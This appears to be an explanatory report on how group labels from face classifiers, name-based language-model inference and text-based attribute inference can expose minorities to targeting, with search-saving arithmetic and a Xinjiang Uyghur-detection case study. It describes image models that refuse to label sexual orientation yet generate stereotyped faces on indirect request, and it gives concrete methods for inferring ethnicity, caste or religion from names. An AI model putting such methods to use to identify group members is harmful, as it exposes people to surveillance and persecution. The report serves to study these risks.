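# How being labelled by group membership can increase people's exposure to surveillance, violence and job loss

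## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments, companies and software systems record which social groups people belong to. An identity card may list a person's ethnicity, a census may record their religion, and a camera system may estimate their gender from their face. A group label is any such mark in a record, image tag, alert or profile. Most group labels have ordinary uses, such as counting a population or describing a photograph to a blind phone user. But a label that helps one official count the members of a minority can help another find, watch or attack them, or take away their jobs. Targeting means choosing people for such harm because of their group label.

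Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that tagging people as members of a group may increase their visibility, and with it their risk of violence, surveillance, job loss or other harm. Visibility here means how easily others can tell that a person belongs to a group. The concern is older than computers, and researchers in AI ethics have restated it for software.

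They studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to a picture to describe what matters most in it. The words may name objects, actions, facial expressions or social groups. Object recognition software instead tries to list every object in view, often so that another machine can act on the list, as when a car steers around an obstacle. Tags are mostly for people. Blind users hear them as descriptions, and others use them to search their own photographs or the web. So a group tag can affect the person in the picture only when somebody reads it or searches for it.

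Katzman and colleagues placed the sentence in a passage on denying people the ability to self-identify, which is the ability to decide whether, how and to whom they state their group membership. Software that sorts faces by gender takes that decision away, sometimes without the person knowing. Katzman and colleagues class this as a harm to individuals and argue that a pattern of it can also harm whole groups. Such a pattern can make social categories look like facts of nature, spread stereotypes, demean people (by misgendering them, for instance) or leave out people the system has no tag for. The last harm they list is exposure to violence, surveillance and job loss.

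The paper offers no evidence for that last item and does not measure it. It surveys five families of methods for measuring unfairness in image taggers, from checking the output for slurs to altering a picture and seeing whether the tags change. These methods examine images, tags or the inner workings of the model, but not what happens to people after the software tags them. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, a companion study by Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), has the same limit. For one set of 17,360 photographs, it found that 65 per cent of the machine-written captions wrongly included at least one word of a kind that a stereotype might explain. Wang and colleagues call this figure an overinclusive upper bound. The study did not examine what happened to the people in the photographs.

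### The source on staying unmarked

The 2023 paper repeats the claim in reverse near its end, arguing that if developers removed the tags for social groups, members of those groups could stay unmarked and would be less vulnerable. Here it does cite support, from *Living Disability Theory* (Hofmann, Kasnitz and colleagues, 2020). Removing the tags also risks erasure, the harm of a group going unrecognised because no label for it exists or nobody applies one.

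That study is about how a visible sign of disability changes the way strangers behave, and it does not cover image tags. Three accessibility researchers and a disability studies scholar, all of them disabled, interviewed one another, wrote up their own experiences and looked for common themes. Reviewing earlier research, they report that some people hide a disability by choosing mainstream devices over assistive ones to avoid discrimination. They add that some of the worst treatment comes when a person who had seemed nondisabled becomes visibly disabled, for example by walking off a vehicle and then collecting a stored wheelchair.

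The citation gives fair support to the modest point that a visible mark can bring worse treatment, but it reports no case of surveillance, violence or dismissal that followed from a label in a computer system. In several of its authors' own stories, the harm came from being invisible instead. Hofmann, who has a fainting disorder that heat makes worse, asked a university for an air-conditioned room. The university would not accept the doctor's loose diagnosis, so Hofmann temporarily changed major to get into a building that had one.

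The most useful passage describes Hofmann riding a bus. She hides her cane from the driver, who might otherwise lower a ramp whose alarm can make her faint, but shows it to the passengers because one of them may need to give up a seat. Whether the mark helps or hurts her depends on who sees it, and she can control that, which a person described in a database seldom can.

### Kinds of harm

Katzman and colleagues rely on their field's standard distinction between representational and allocational harm. Representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a social group, and so the group's standing. An everyday example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Allocational harm occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026)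 gives the example of résumé-screening software that favours men, or candidates with white-sounding names.

Job loss is clearly an allocational harm, but violence and surveillance fit neither category well. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted harms into five categories, adding poorer service for some groups, interpersonal harm and harm to society to the original two. They put violence facilitated by technology under interpersonal harm, along with invasions of privacy such as the feeling of being watched. They put surveillance regimes that single out people of colour under harm to society. They too connect the denial of self-identification with surveillance and wrongful arrest in a single sentence.

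The usual scheme also fits badly because of the order it assumes. *Reflections and New Directions* describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias, meaning that a group is first portrayed in a demeaning way and then receives an unequal share. Targeting can happen without that sequence. If an employer already refuses to work with gay colleagues, a label that reveals who is gay is enough to let the employer act on that prejudice, even if nobody's beliefs about gay people change.

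The categories also influence what researchers measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of the ethical qualities of AI systems from 257 papers, mostly published between 2017 and August 2023. None of the measures concerned violence facilitated by technology. The paper also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users later suffered. Some of the privacy measures are close to the subject of this report. One estimates how often an attacker would correctly infer a sensitive fact about a person, but it doesn't measure what happens to that person afterwards.

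Rismani and colleagues borrow two terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and harm is what people actually experience. In these terms, a group label is at most a hazard. Their review does not mention violence, but it covers only computing research, so evidence may still exist elsewhere. That evidence has to come largely from outside the literature in which the claim appeared.

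### Classification and identification

In group classification, software assigns a person to a group, which it can do without knowing who the person is. Identification means establishing who a particular person is, as when a phone labels a face in a holiday picture with a friend's name.

Even a snack machine can classify people by group. In December 2023 a contractor installed 29 snack machines at the University of Waterloo in Canada, each with an optical sensor and software that estimated the gender and age of people nearby. This became known in February 2024, when one machine malfunctioned and displayed an error message that mentioned facial recognition. Estimating that someone is "male, about twenty" does not require knowing who he is. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), however, the machines had captured identifiable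 images of faces to produce the estimates. Classifying people by group is different from identifying them, but the data collected for one can often be used for the other.

European law also distinguishes biometric identification from biometric categorisation. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, describes identification as comparing a person's features with those of people in a database to establish identity, and categorisation as assigning people to categories based on such features.

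Older technology often combines a person's group label with their name and address. For example, a register is an official list of people and their personal details, which can include religion or ethnicity. Many labels are based on a proxy, which is information used to infer group membership, such as a surname, a language, an address or an app on a phone.

### Four links

For a label to cause the harm that Katzman and colleagues describe, four things have to happen.

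1. Somebody, or some software, makes the label.
2. The label attaches to a person whom others can find.
3. The label reaches someone with both the will and the power to do harm.
4. That party acts on it.

A group label can expose people to harm even when it is false. A false positive is a person who carries the label without belonging to the group, and precision is the share of labelled people who do belong. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the group's share of the population. When software searches for a rare group, even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more false positives than members. Low precision may make the label less useful, but it does not protect the people who carry it. Shelby and colleagues point out that others can discriminate against someone based on a wrong inference about their sexuality.

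Many labels fail at the second link because they do not lead to a particular person. A total such as "forty women passed the machine today" is one example. A name and an address would lead to someone, but a name is not essential. An alert that a camera has just detected a Uyghur face gives police a place and a time, which may be all they need to find the person.

Sociology is more useful than computing for understanding the remaining links. *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization* (Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the sociologists Link and Phelan. They hold that labelling amounts to stigma only when it occurs together with stereotyping, the separation of "us" from "them", and discrimination or loss of status, and when there is social, political and economic power to enforce it. On this account, the same label can be harmless or ruinous depending on who holds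 it. A snack company that learns a student's gender wants to sell chocolate. A hostile stranger may want to harm the person but have no means of reaching them. A tax office has the means to do harm but usually no wish to, though a change of government could alter that.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Even if all four links hold in a case, the label may have made no difference, because the attacker might have found the same person by other means. The test is therefore whether the person would have suffered as much harm without the label. If R₁ is the person's risk of harm with the label and R₀ is the risk without it, with everything else the same, then the effect of the label is R₁ − R₀. Investigators can often estimate R₁ from what happened, but nobody can observe R₀ for the same person at the same time. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to infer R₀.

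In an invented example, police in a town detain 200 members of a minority, and 180 of the arrest files contain a group label. If informers and surnames would have led the police to 190 of the 200 anyway, the label accounts for only ten arrests, even though it appears in 180 files.

R₀ is high wherever group membership is already visible. Kasnitz, who co-wrote *Living Disability Theory*, has a disorder that affects all voluntary movement and speech, and writes of standing out on entering any room. People in that room would learn nothing from a tag reading "disabled", though a stranger searching photographs online might. Hofmann's disorder is usually invisible, so the same tag would reveal something that she otherwise chooses when to disclose.

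When a label appears in a case of harm, it may have played any of three parts. First, it may have determined who was harmed, because the attacker had no other practical way to tell members from outsiders. In such cases, the result of a test depends on whether it measures harm to individuals or the total amount of harm. If the police have a quota of 200 arrests and will fill it regardless, removing the label spares some people and exposes others. Each person arrested because of the label is worse off for it, but removing the label would not reduce the number of arrests.

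The label may instead have saved time and staff in an existing campaign, where the attacker could have found the same people through neighbours or house-to-house searches. How much harm this adds depends on what was limiting the campaign. If it was short of officers, the saving means more victims, or the same victims sooner, with less time to flee. The saving may add very little harm if the police already had more officers than they could use.

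Or the label may only record a decision already made. For example, a manager might decide to dismiss an employee for being Muslim and then write the employee's religion in their file. The entry is good evidence of targeting, but it did not contribute to the dismissal. It could still cause a later dismissal if another employer with the same prejudice obtained the file.

Dates help to tell these cases apart, since a label added after a decision cannot have prompted it. Comparing labelled and unlabelled members of the same group also helps if they are otherwise alike, but often they are not. People missing from a register may be recent arrivals, for example, or may already have been in hiding. An experiment could change only the label and hold everything else fixed, but this is impossible for events such as massacres. False positives offer a partial substitute. If people are treated as members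 of a group after being wrongly labelled as such, their actual membership cannot be the reason. The label still might not be the reason either, because the surname or face shape that caused the software's error might have led a police officer to make the same mistake without it.

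## How software assigns people to groups, and how much searching that saves

Assigning a stranger to a group once required a clerk, an informer or a form that the stranger filled in. Software can now do it for millions of people, from a photograph, a name or a few paragraphs of writing. Many of the labels are wrong, but they can still greatly shorten a search for members of a small group, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

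### From a photograph to a label

A face classifier begins with photographs that people have already labelled. *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an article by IPVM, a publication on the video surveillance industry, describes how researchers made one such set. For a paper published in 2018, four researchers photographed 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. A hundred were Uyghur, a hundred Tibetan and a hundred Korean, all aged 18 to 22, and the researchers controlled their pose and lighting. One of the four worked at Curtin University in Australia, which later found that this researcher had not obtained the students' informed consent. The consent form did not mention that the photographs would help software tell ethnic groups apart.

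The next step is to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. Kosinski and Wang explain in the author note to *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* that face recognition programs already do this so that they can compare two lists to determine whether two pictures show the same person. The lists also differ in regular ways between groups of people, so a developer can take the lists from a program built for identification and use them to classify people by group. Training finds the combination of numbers that best separates the labelled groups.

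For a new face, the trained classifier produces a score for each group, often a probability. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person receives the label. A high threshold produces few labels, most of them correct, but misses many members of the group. Lowering it identifies more members but also mislabels more outsiders. The output can be a word in a file or an alert on a screen. According to IPVM, Chinese police receive such alerts when a camera films someone who looks Uyghur.

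The Dalian researchers reported 78 per cent accuracy, against the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three equal groups. But their training photographs included no Han Chinese, the country's majority, so the figure doesn't show how often the method would label a Han passer-by as Uyghur. On most Chinese streets, that would be the most common opportunity for error.

### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

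Ethnicity is often visible to some degree, but Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to classify people by sexual orientation, which supposedly does not show in a face. Their 2018 study used 35,326 pictures from an American dating website, about half of them of people looking for same-sex partners. Everyone in the study was white. They ran the pictures through an existing face recognition network and trained a simple statistical model on its numerical output.

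Their headline figures are easy to misread because, as Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell explain in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, the test measures how often the software picks the right person from a pair in which one is gay and one is straight. Random guessing would be right half the time. With one photograph of each person, the software was right for 81 per cent of pairs of men and 71 per cent of pairs of women. With five photographs of each, it was right for 91 and 83 per cent. Human judges were right for 61 per cent of pairs of men and 54 per cent of pairs of women, according to Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*.

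Wang and Kosinski argued that the software was partly detecting the shape of the face. Using the facial outline alone, its accuracy was 75 per cent for men and 63 per cent for women, and an outline is hard to change with a razor or make-up. They linked this to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. In a later note, they insisted that the study was not about the origins of sexual orientation and does not prove the theory.

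Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked on machine learning at Google, and Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, thought grooming and camera angle were a likelier explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Men attracted only to women were 35 per cent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and straight women wore eyeshadow far more often than lesbians. Given a straight woman and a lesbian, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and flipping a coin when both or neither did, gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length and lipstick, raised this to 70 per cent, almost exactly the software's accuracy from one photograph. The critics also suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller,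 so even measurements of a face's outline might reflect camera angle.

Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested these explanations on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The method worked again, scoring 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. Some results went against the critics. Leuner found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, and the classifier gave the critics' own portraits the same labels when their glasses, make-up and facial hair changed, although that test covered only a handful of faces. But Leuner also trained a classifier on pictures so blurred that only broad areas of colour remained, and it kept most of the advantage over chance, scoring 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women.

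Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further and masked dating photographs until only a thin border of background was left. Software could still classify people's sexual orientation better than chance from the border alone, or from just three numbers giving the brightness of each colour channel. On average, gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men, and gay people wore glasses in their pictures more often. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski agreed that this kind of research concerns facial images, which also reflect self-presentation, image quality and head orientation. These studies leave open whether face shape also helps predict sexual orientation.

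The original figures are also in some doubt. Gelman (2024), in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, passed on a reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski had posted online, done by an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator. When they shuffled the records and repeated the published selection procedure, every score fell below 57 per cent. Gelman had not checked this work. According to a comment in the posted code, some variables had been removed and a little random noise added to others, so results might differ slightly, but a drop from 81 per cent to under 57 is a large difference. If the reanalysis is right, it undermines the 2018 numbers, but not the finding that dating photographs contain clues to sexual orientation, which Leuner and Dawei Wang each supported with separate sets of photographs.

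Whether the clue is a jaw or a beard makes little difference to a person who fears exposure, as long as it also appears in the pictures others hold. The evidence that it does is weak, because the dating photographs came from people who had chosen how to present themselves and wanted possible partners to know their orientation. Kosinski and Wang answer that the classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures. But people choose those too, and the gay men in that sample had liked pages with names such as "I love being gay". Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human judges picked out gay men with 58 per cent accuracy from pictures on social media, but only 52 per cent when friends had posted the pictures. A passport photograph or a frame from a street camera may contain even fewer clues.

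Kosinski also argues that changing one's appearance would be a poor defence, because an algorithm for predicting politics would soon adjust if, for example, liberals took to wearing cowboy hats. But the algorithm would need new, correctly labelled photographs to do so, and people hiding their politics are unlikely to supply them.

### Whether appearance can reveal gender at all

Os Keyes, the researcher whose tweet first drew wide attention to the Dalian paper, raised an objection to gender classifiers that better data cannot answer, though it might reduce the errors described so far. Drawing on Keyes's 2018 paper *The Misgendering Machines*, Katzman and colleagues argue that these systems assume that appearance reveals gender and that there are only two genders. If a person's gender is what they know and state themselves to be, a photograph does not contain that information. Katzman and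 colleagues treat an apparently perfect score as a sign of a problem, because no system could actually achieve one.

For most people, appearance matches stated gender, so a developer can report high accuracy even if its software repeatedly mislabels the same minority. If the software labels a trans woman as male, the label is false by her own account, but the software may have worked exactly as its developers intended. A larger training set labelled in the same way would produce the same result.

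Sexual orientation raises a similar difficulty. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, note that same-sex identity, desire and behaviour overlap imperfectly, so a classifier that outputs "gay" or "straight" relies on a definition that the person might not share. They suggest at least adding a third category for uncertain cases.

Keyes's objection is a strong reason to distrust claims that the software is accurate, but it is less reassuring about targeting, because false labels can also expose people to harm.

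### Names, places and apps

A list of names can be enough to classify people by group. In the United States, researchers have long estimated a person's race by combining how common their surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where they live. This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, needs detailed census data that few other countries publish. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tried a simpler method, giving a language model a name, a place and a list of categories, and asking it to choose a category.

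In Florida, where voters state their own race when they register, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the race of 83.8 per cent of 10,000 voters, compared with 68.2 per cent for the older method. The difference was largest for Black voters, of whom the model correctly identified 81.7 per cent and the older method 48.8 per cent. Much of the gain came from first names, because the older method used only surnames in this comparison.

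The method works far better for some groups than for others. Lebanon's voter rolls record religious sect, and Gemini correctly classified 64.3 per cent of a sample of 3,500 voters into one of seven sects. It correctly identified 97.4 per cent of the Armenian Orthodox, whose names are distinctive, but only 12.2 per cent of Roman Catholics. In land records from the Indian state of Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, it identified 97.3 per cent of the people from Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities. The figure was 48 per cent among village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names indicate caste less consistently.

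These percentages are detection rates. Dasanaike drew equal numbers from each group, which allows a fair comparison between them, but the results therefore do not measure how many outsiders the model would wrongly assign to a small group in an ordinary population.

Dasanaike aims to help social scientists study matters such as political representation where governments do not record ethnicity. France, for instance, prohibits collecting such data. A persecutor could use the same method. Even if a state leaves religion off its electoral roll, a language model can infer it from the published names, and Dasanaike obtained full rolls for several countries from public websites and online archives.

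Knowing where someone lives can help software guess their group from their name, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the record. Giving Gemini a Florida voter's county improved its accuracy by about six percentage points when it had only the surname, and by one point when it had the full name. In a separate sample of 1,000 local officials, adding the city to the full name raised accuracy from 81.4 to 90.4 per cent. But adding the city lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 80.5 to 60 per cent.

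Apps and online habits can also be proxies for group membership. Having an app for finding gay partners or Islamic prayer times is easy to interpret. Kosinski and Wang recall that Kosinski's 2013 study inferred intimate traits from Facebook "Likes", the pages and posts that users had publicly approved of, and that within weeks Facebook stopped showing Likes to the public by default. Kosinski also lists purchase records, browsing logs and voice recordings as proxies. Such data can be used even if the person has never posted a photograph or written anything about the group.

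### Clues in writing and pictures

People also reveal their circumstances when writing about something else. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. For their main experiment, the researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models. The models' first answers matched the researchers' labels up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour and in 1/240 of the time.

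This was an early result for language models, and the 85 per cent measures agreement with careful human readers, not with what the Reddit users would have said about themselves. The eight attributes did not include ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The saving in labour is probably more important for targeting, because a police force could always have assigned an officer to read one suspect's letters but could not have done so for everyone in a city.

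Later studies have extended the method. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even relatively simple models can infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) infers that the writer of a short post lives in Qatar because the post mentions a roundabout in the "Industrial Area", a crowded mall and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The post also mentions Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer, but this is at most weak evidence of the writer's religion, since people of any faith in a Muslim country may plan their shopping around it.

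*Beyond PII* (2025) notes that removing names and cities from a text does little about indirect clues, such as a landmark, which can reveal the city just as well.

Researchers usually score such inferences by counting correct answers. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formally defines the attacker's goal as maximising the number of correctly inferred attributes across all users. This count is a poor measure of the danger to a small group. If one person in a hundred belongs to the group, an attacker who always answers "not a member" will be right about 99 per cent of people but identify no members.

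Language models can also process photographs, but companies often train them to decline questions about sensitive traits. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested one image model from Google and one from OpenAI on AI-generated faces. Both consistently refused to label the person in a picture as gay or straight. When the researchers instead asked for a version of a face that looked gay or straight, with no flags or added partners, the Google model almost always produced one, and the OpenAI model usually did. Other software could then tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy.

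The people in these pictures are not real, so the experiment provides no evidence that the models could recognise a real gay person. It does show that a model that refuses to answer can still contain a stereotype of what gay people look like. A classifier built on that stereotype would tend to select people who fit it, including straight people.

### How much searching a label saves

Three numbers determine how much any of these methods helps in a search: the group's base rate, p; the detection rate, s, which is the share of members that the software flags; and the false positive rate, f, which is the share of outsiders that it flags. Flagged members then make up a fraction sp of the population, and flagged outsiders a fraction f(1 − p). This gives the precision of the labels:

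precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

A searcher who stops people at random finds a member with probability p. Dividing precision by p shows how many times more productive it is to check flagged people instead:

saving = s / (sp + f(1 − p))

In an invented example, a town has 10,000 people, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of a group's members and 5 per cent of outsiders. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the town, it has 100 members. The software flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 outsiders. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 90 out of 585, or about 15 per cent. Someone searching at random would have to check about 9,000 people to find 90 members, so the software makes the search about 15 times shorter. The table gives illustrative figures for the same classifier and groups of other sizes.

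| Base rate | Members flagged | Outsiders flagged | Precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 17.7 times |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 15.4 times |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 6.7 times |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 7,200 | 100 | 99% | 1.2 times |

The labels are most precise when the group is large, but they save little searching there because four in five random checks would find a member anyway. When the group is rare, the labels are mostly wrong but save the most searching. The saving cannot exceed s/f, which is 18 for this classifier, however small the group is.

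The same arithmetic underlies much of the dispute over Wang and Kosinski's study. Gelman and colleagues assume that 4 per cent of adults are gay and that a classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of gay people and 90 per cent of straight people. Only 27 per cent of the people it labelled gay would then be gay. Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to label 96 per cent of straight people correctly before half of its "gay" labels were correct. Gelman and colleagues conclude that such methods are unreliable, and they are right when it comes to judging any one person. But the classifier would still help someone hunting for gay people, because a person it flagged would be nearly seven times as likely to be gay as an adult picked at random.

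As a warning, Kosinski and Wang calculate how much a classifier could help someone searching for gay men. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the classifier scores highest, 47 would be gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. The top 30 would include 23 gay men, and the top ten would include nine. Narrowing the selection makes the labels more reliable but leaves most of the gay men unflagged. The least certain part of the example is its assumption that the classifier would work as well on these men as it did on users of a dating site.

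Even a poor classifier saves some searching if it flags members more often than outsiders. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, and the classifier flags 60 per cent of members and 40 per cent of outsiders. Searching only the people it flags would find members about 1.5 times as often as searching at random. That is a small saving, but it could still matter to a police force with few officers.

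In the town with 100 members, 495 people who do not belong to the group come under suspicion. If officers check the label by questioning these outsiders or searching their phones, most may go free after an intrusion they would otherwise have escaped. If officers treat the label as proof, the outsiders suffer whatever the members suffer and make up more than five in six of the victims.

The calculation is also somewhat reassuring for members whom the software misses. Once the searcher has checked all 585 flagged people, ten members remain among the 9,415 others. Finding one of them by random checks would take about 940 attempts, compared with 100 at the start. Although the classifier makes it much easier to find many members of a small group, it helps little in finding all of them.

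The relevant base rate is the group's share of the population in the place searched. A minority may make up 1 per cent of a country but 80 per cent of one district, and a persecutor who knows this can search that district and gain very little from a face classifier. If members of the same minority live scattered among other people and have no distinctive dress or surnames, a label may be the only practical way to find them. Their risk without the label (R₀ in the previous section) is then low, so the label can add more to it.

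Narrow proxies can be especially dangerous to scattered groups. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, and one member in five has an app made for the group, as does one outsider in a thousand. A search for the app misses 80 per cent of the members, but about two-thirds of the people it finds belong to the group. Compared with checking people at random, this cuts the number of people checked per member found by a factor of about 67, far more than the face classifier does.

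A searcher can also combine proxies. If the 585 flagged townspeople pass through a second classifier with the same error rates, and the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, about 81 members and 25 outsiders remain, and precision rises from 15 to 77 per cent. Errors based on surnames and neighbourhoods are often not independent, and Dasanaike cites research showing that this overlap biases the older American method for minorities. If the second proxy mostly repeated the first, many of the same outsiders would remain flagged.

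## Xinjiang: face labels, automated flags and detention

China's government has bought face classifiers, which police have used to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic minority of about 12 million people who live mainly in Xinjiang, in the far west. The government began a campaign there against "violent terrorism" in 2014, and repression grew much harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party chief. According to Human Rights Watch's *China decade of impunity for crimes against Uyghurs* (2026), officials then detained an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps.

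Accounts of this campaign often mention two kinds of software together. Uyghur face detection is a form of group classification that estimates from a camera image whether a passer-by is Uyghur. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combined records about named residents of Xinjiang and flagged some of them for officials to check. The evidence linking the IJOP to detention is much stronger than the evidence linking face detection to it.

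### The police standard and the tenders

Chinese ministries issue detailed technical standards, and public buyers write these into their tenders. IPVM obtained a 2017 draft of the Ministry of Public Security's standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. The draft listed "ethnicity recognition" as a function, with two possible results, Uyghur and non-Uyghur.

Healy (2021) explains in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* that the ministry never published that draft. Healy works for IPVM and wrote the report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. A similar national standard from the same year called for software that could detect "ethnicity" and "skin color" but named no group. Healy reads "ethnicity" in these standards as shorthand for "Uyghur", partly because many tenders name Uyghurs explicitly. Ethnicity detection is officially only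 a recommendation, though a supplier of the standards advised treating recommendations as mandatory.

IPVM found that the draft required only 70 per cent accuracy. If a system correctly classified 70 per cent of Uyghurs and 70 per cent of everyone else, it could make a search at most 2.3 times shorter, by the arithmetic in the previous section. In a city where one resident in a thousand is Uyghur, more than 99 per cent of its alerts would be false. Suppliers may have exceeded the minimum, but IPVM expected serious errors because the facial differences are subtle and street footage is often poor.

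IPVM also found 12 government projects outside Xinjiang that required Uyghur detection, most of them dated between January 2018 and October 2019. The buyers included the provincial police of Gansu, district police in Beijing and Chongqing, a court in Guangxi and a paramilitary police unit in the port of Qingdao. One project, in the city of Suqian, required software to analyse pictures of passers-by for their age and gender, whether they wore glasses and whether they were Uyghur. IPVM thought there were almost certainly more, since many tender documents are online only briefly or not at all.

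A tender is good evidence of what a police force wanted, but it doesn't prove that the software was delivered and worked, or that an officer stopped anyone because of it.

### What the companies built, and their replies

Documents from the suppliers show that several had at least built the feature. A confidential Huawei report dated 8 January 2018 describes a joint test with Megvii, one of China's largest face recognition companies. Megvii supplied the recognition software, and Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and storage. The testers checked dozens of "basic functions", including a Uyghur alarm, and recorded that the alarm passed. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports that the file was on Huawei's website and could be found with an ordinary web search. Huawei deleted it after IPVM asked for comment.

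Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii replied that it does not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but it would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander" and said that face recognition in public places did not target any ethnic group.

The test report does not contradict Huawei's reply, which is about use, because the report names no place where police installed the system. Huawei later added that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. That claim is harder to reconcile with a patent application that Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed jointly in July 2018, which Healy describes as covering a system that sorts passers-by into Han Chinese and Uyghurs. Companies do patent things they never build, but Huawei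 had evidently worked on the idea.

Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, offered police a "real-time warning for Uighurs", according to support documents for its police platform described in the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021). Another warning, for "non-local Uighurs", worked in testing, according to an internal report from March 2019 cited in Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. A face cannot reveal where somebody lives, so the system presumably also had to match the face to a named person and then to a record of residence.

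A guide to another Dahua product listed "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the kinds of people police could track. Nobody outside the company or the police appears to know what put a person in that category. Dahua had said a few months earlier that it did not sell products with an ethnicity-focused recognition function. It said this after an engineer, Serge Bazanski, found a field for Uyghurs in code it had published. The Los Angeles Times could not establish whether any police force had used the warnings, and Dahua did not answer its questions.

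IPVM reported that Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview, three of China's biggest camera makers, helped the government draft the police standards. In Context's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*, Dahua calls this false and says it did not work on the part of the document that mentions ethnic groups.

In 2019 Hikvision, the largest surveillance camera maker, listed Uyghur detection on its Chinese website as a feature of one of its cameras. In July 2022 it said it had stopped fitting cameras with software that could identify minorities. But that December a county government on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision equipment that included Uyghur detection as standard, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). The contract may have copied an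 old product description; if it didn't, Hikvision's statement was untrue.

Alibaba's cloud computing division offered websites a filter called Cloud Shield, which scanned text, pictures and video for pornography, spam and politically sensitive material. Its instructions for programmers described a setting for detecting whether a face was Uyghur. Healy concludes that a website could have used it to flag pictures and videos of Uyghurs for review or removal. The label would then have gone to a content moderator, and the immediate harm would have been censorship.

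Alibaba said in December 2020 that it was "dismayed" to learn of the feature. Hong Kong Free Press' *Alibaba dismayed that Alibaba Cloud developed feature* (2020) reports the company's claims that it had used the technology only to test capabilities, that no customer had deployed it, and that it had removed all ethnic tags from its products. But Borak's *Alibaba says Uygur-tracking facial recognition violates company values, removes software*, written for the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, reports that Alibaba Cloud had advertised the feature on its official Chinese website, with sample code. This makes it less likely that the feature was only a test, since companies do not usually give customers instructions for a private test, but it may still be true that no customer used it.

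Most of this evidence comes from one publication, IPVM, which is openly hostile to the companies. Its claims are still fairly credible, because it found many of the documents on the companies' own websites, and the companies generally responded by deleting the documents and rarely called them forgeries.

### Cameras in use

The best public evidence that police used Uyghur detection comes from a *New York Times* investigation by Paul Mozur, which The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019) summarises. Mozur interviewed five people with direct knowledge of the systems and examined police databases. In the central city of Sanmenxia, one system checked whether residents were Uyghur 500,000 times in a month. Police in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou also used the technology, which recorded when Uyghurs came and went.

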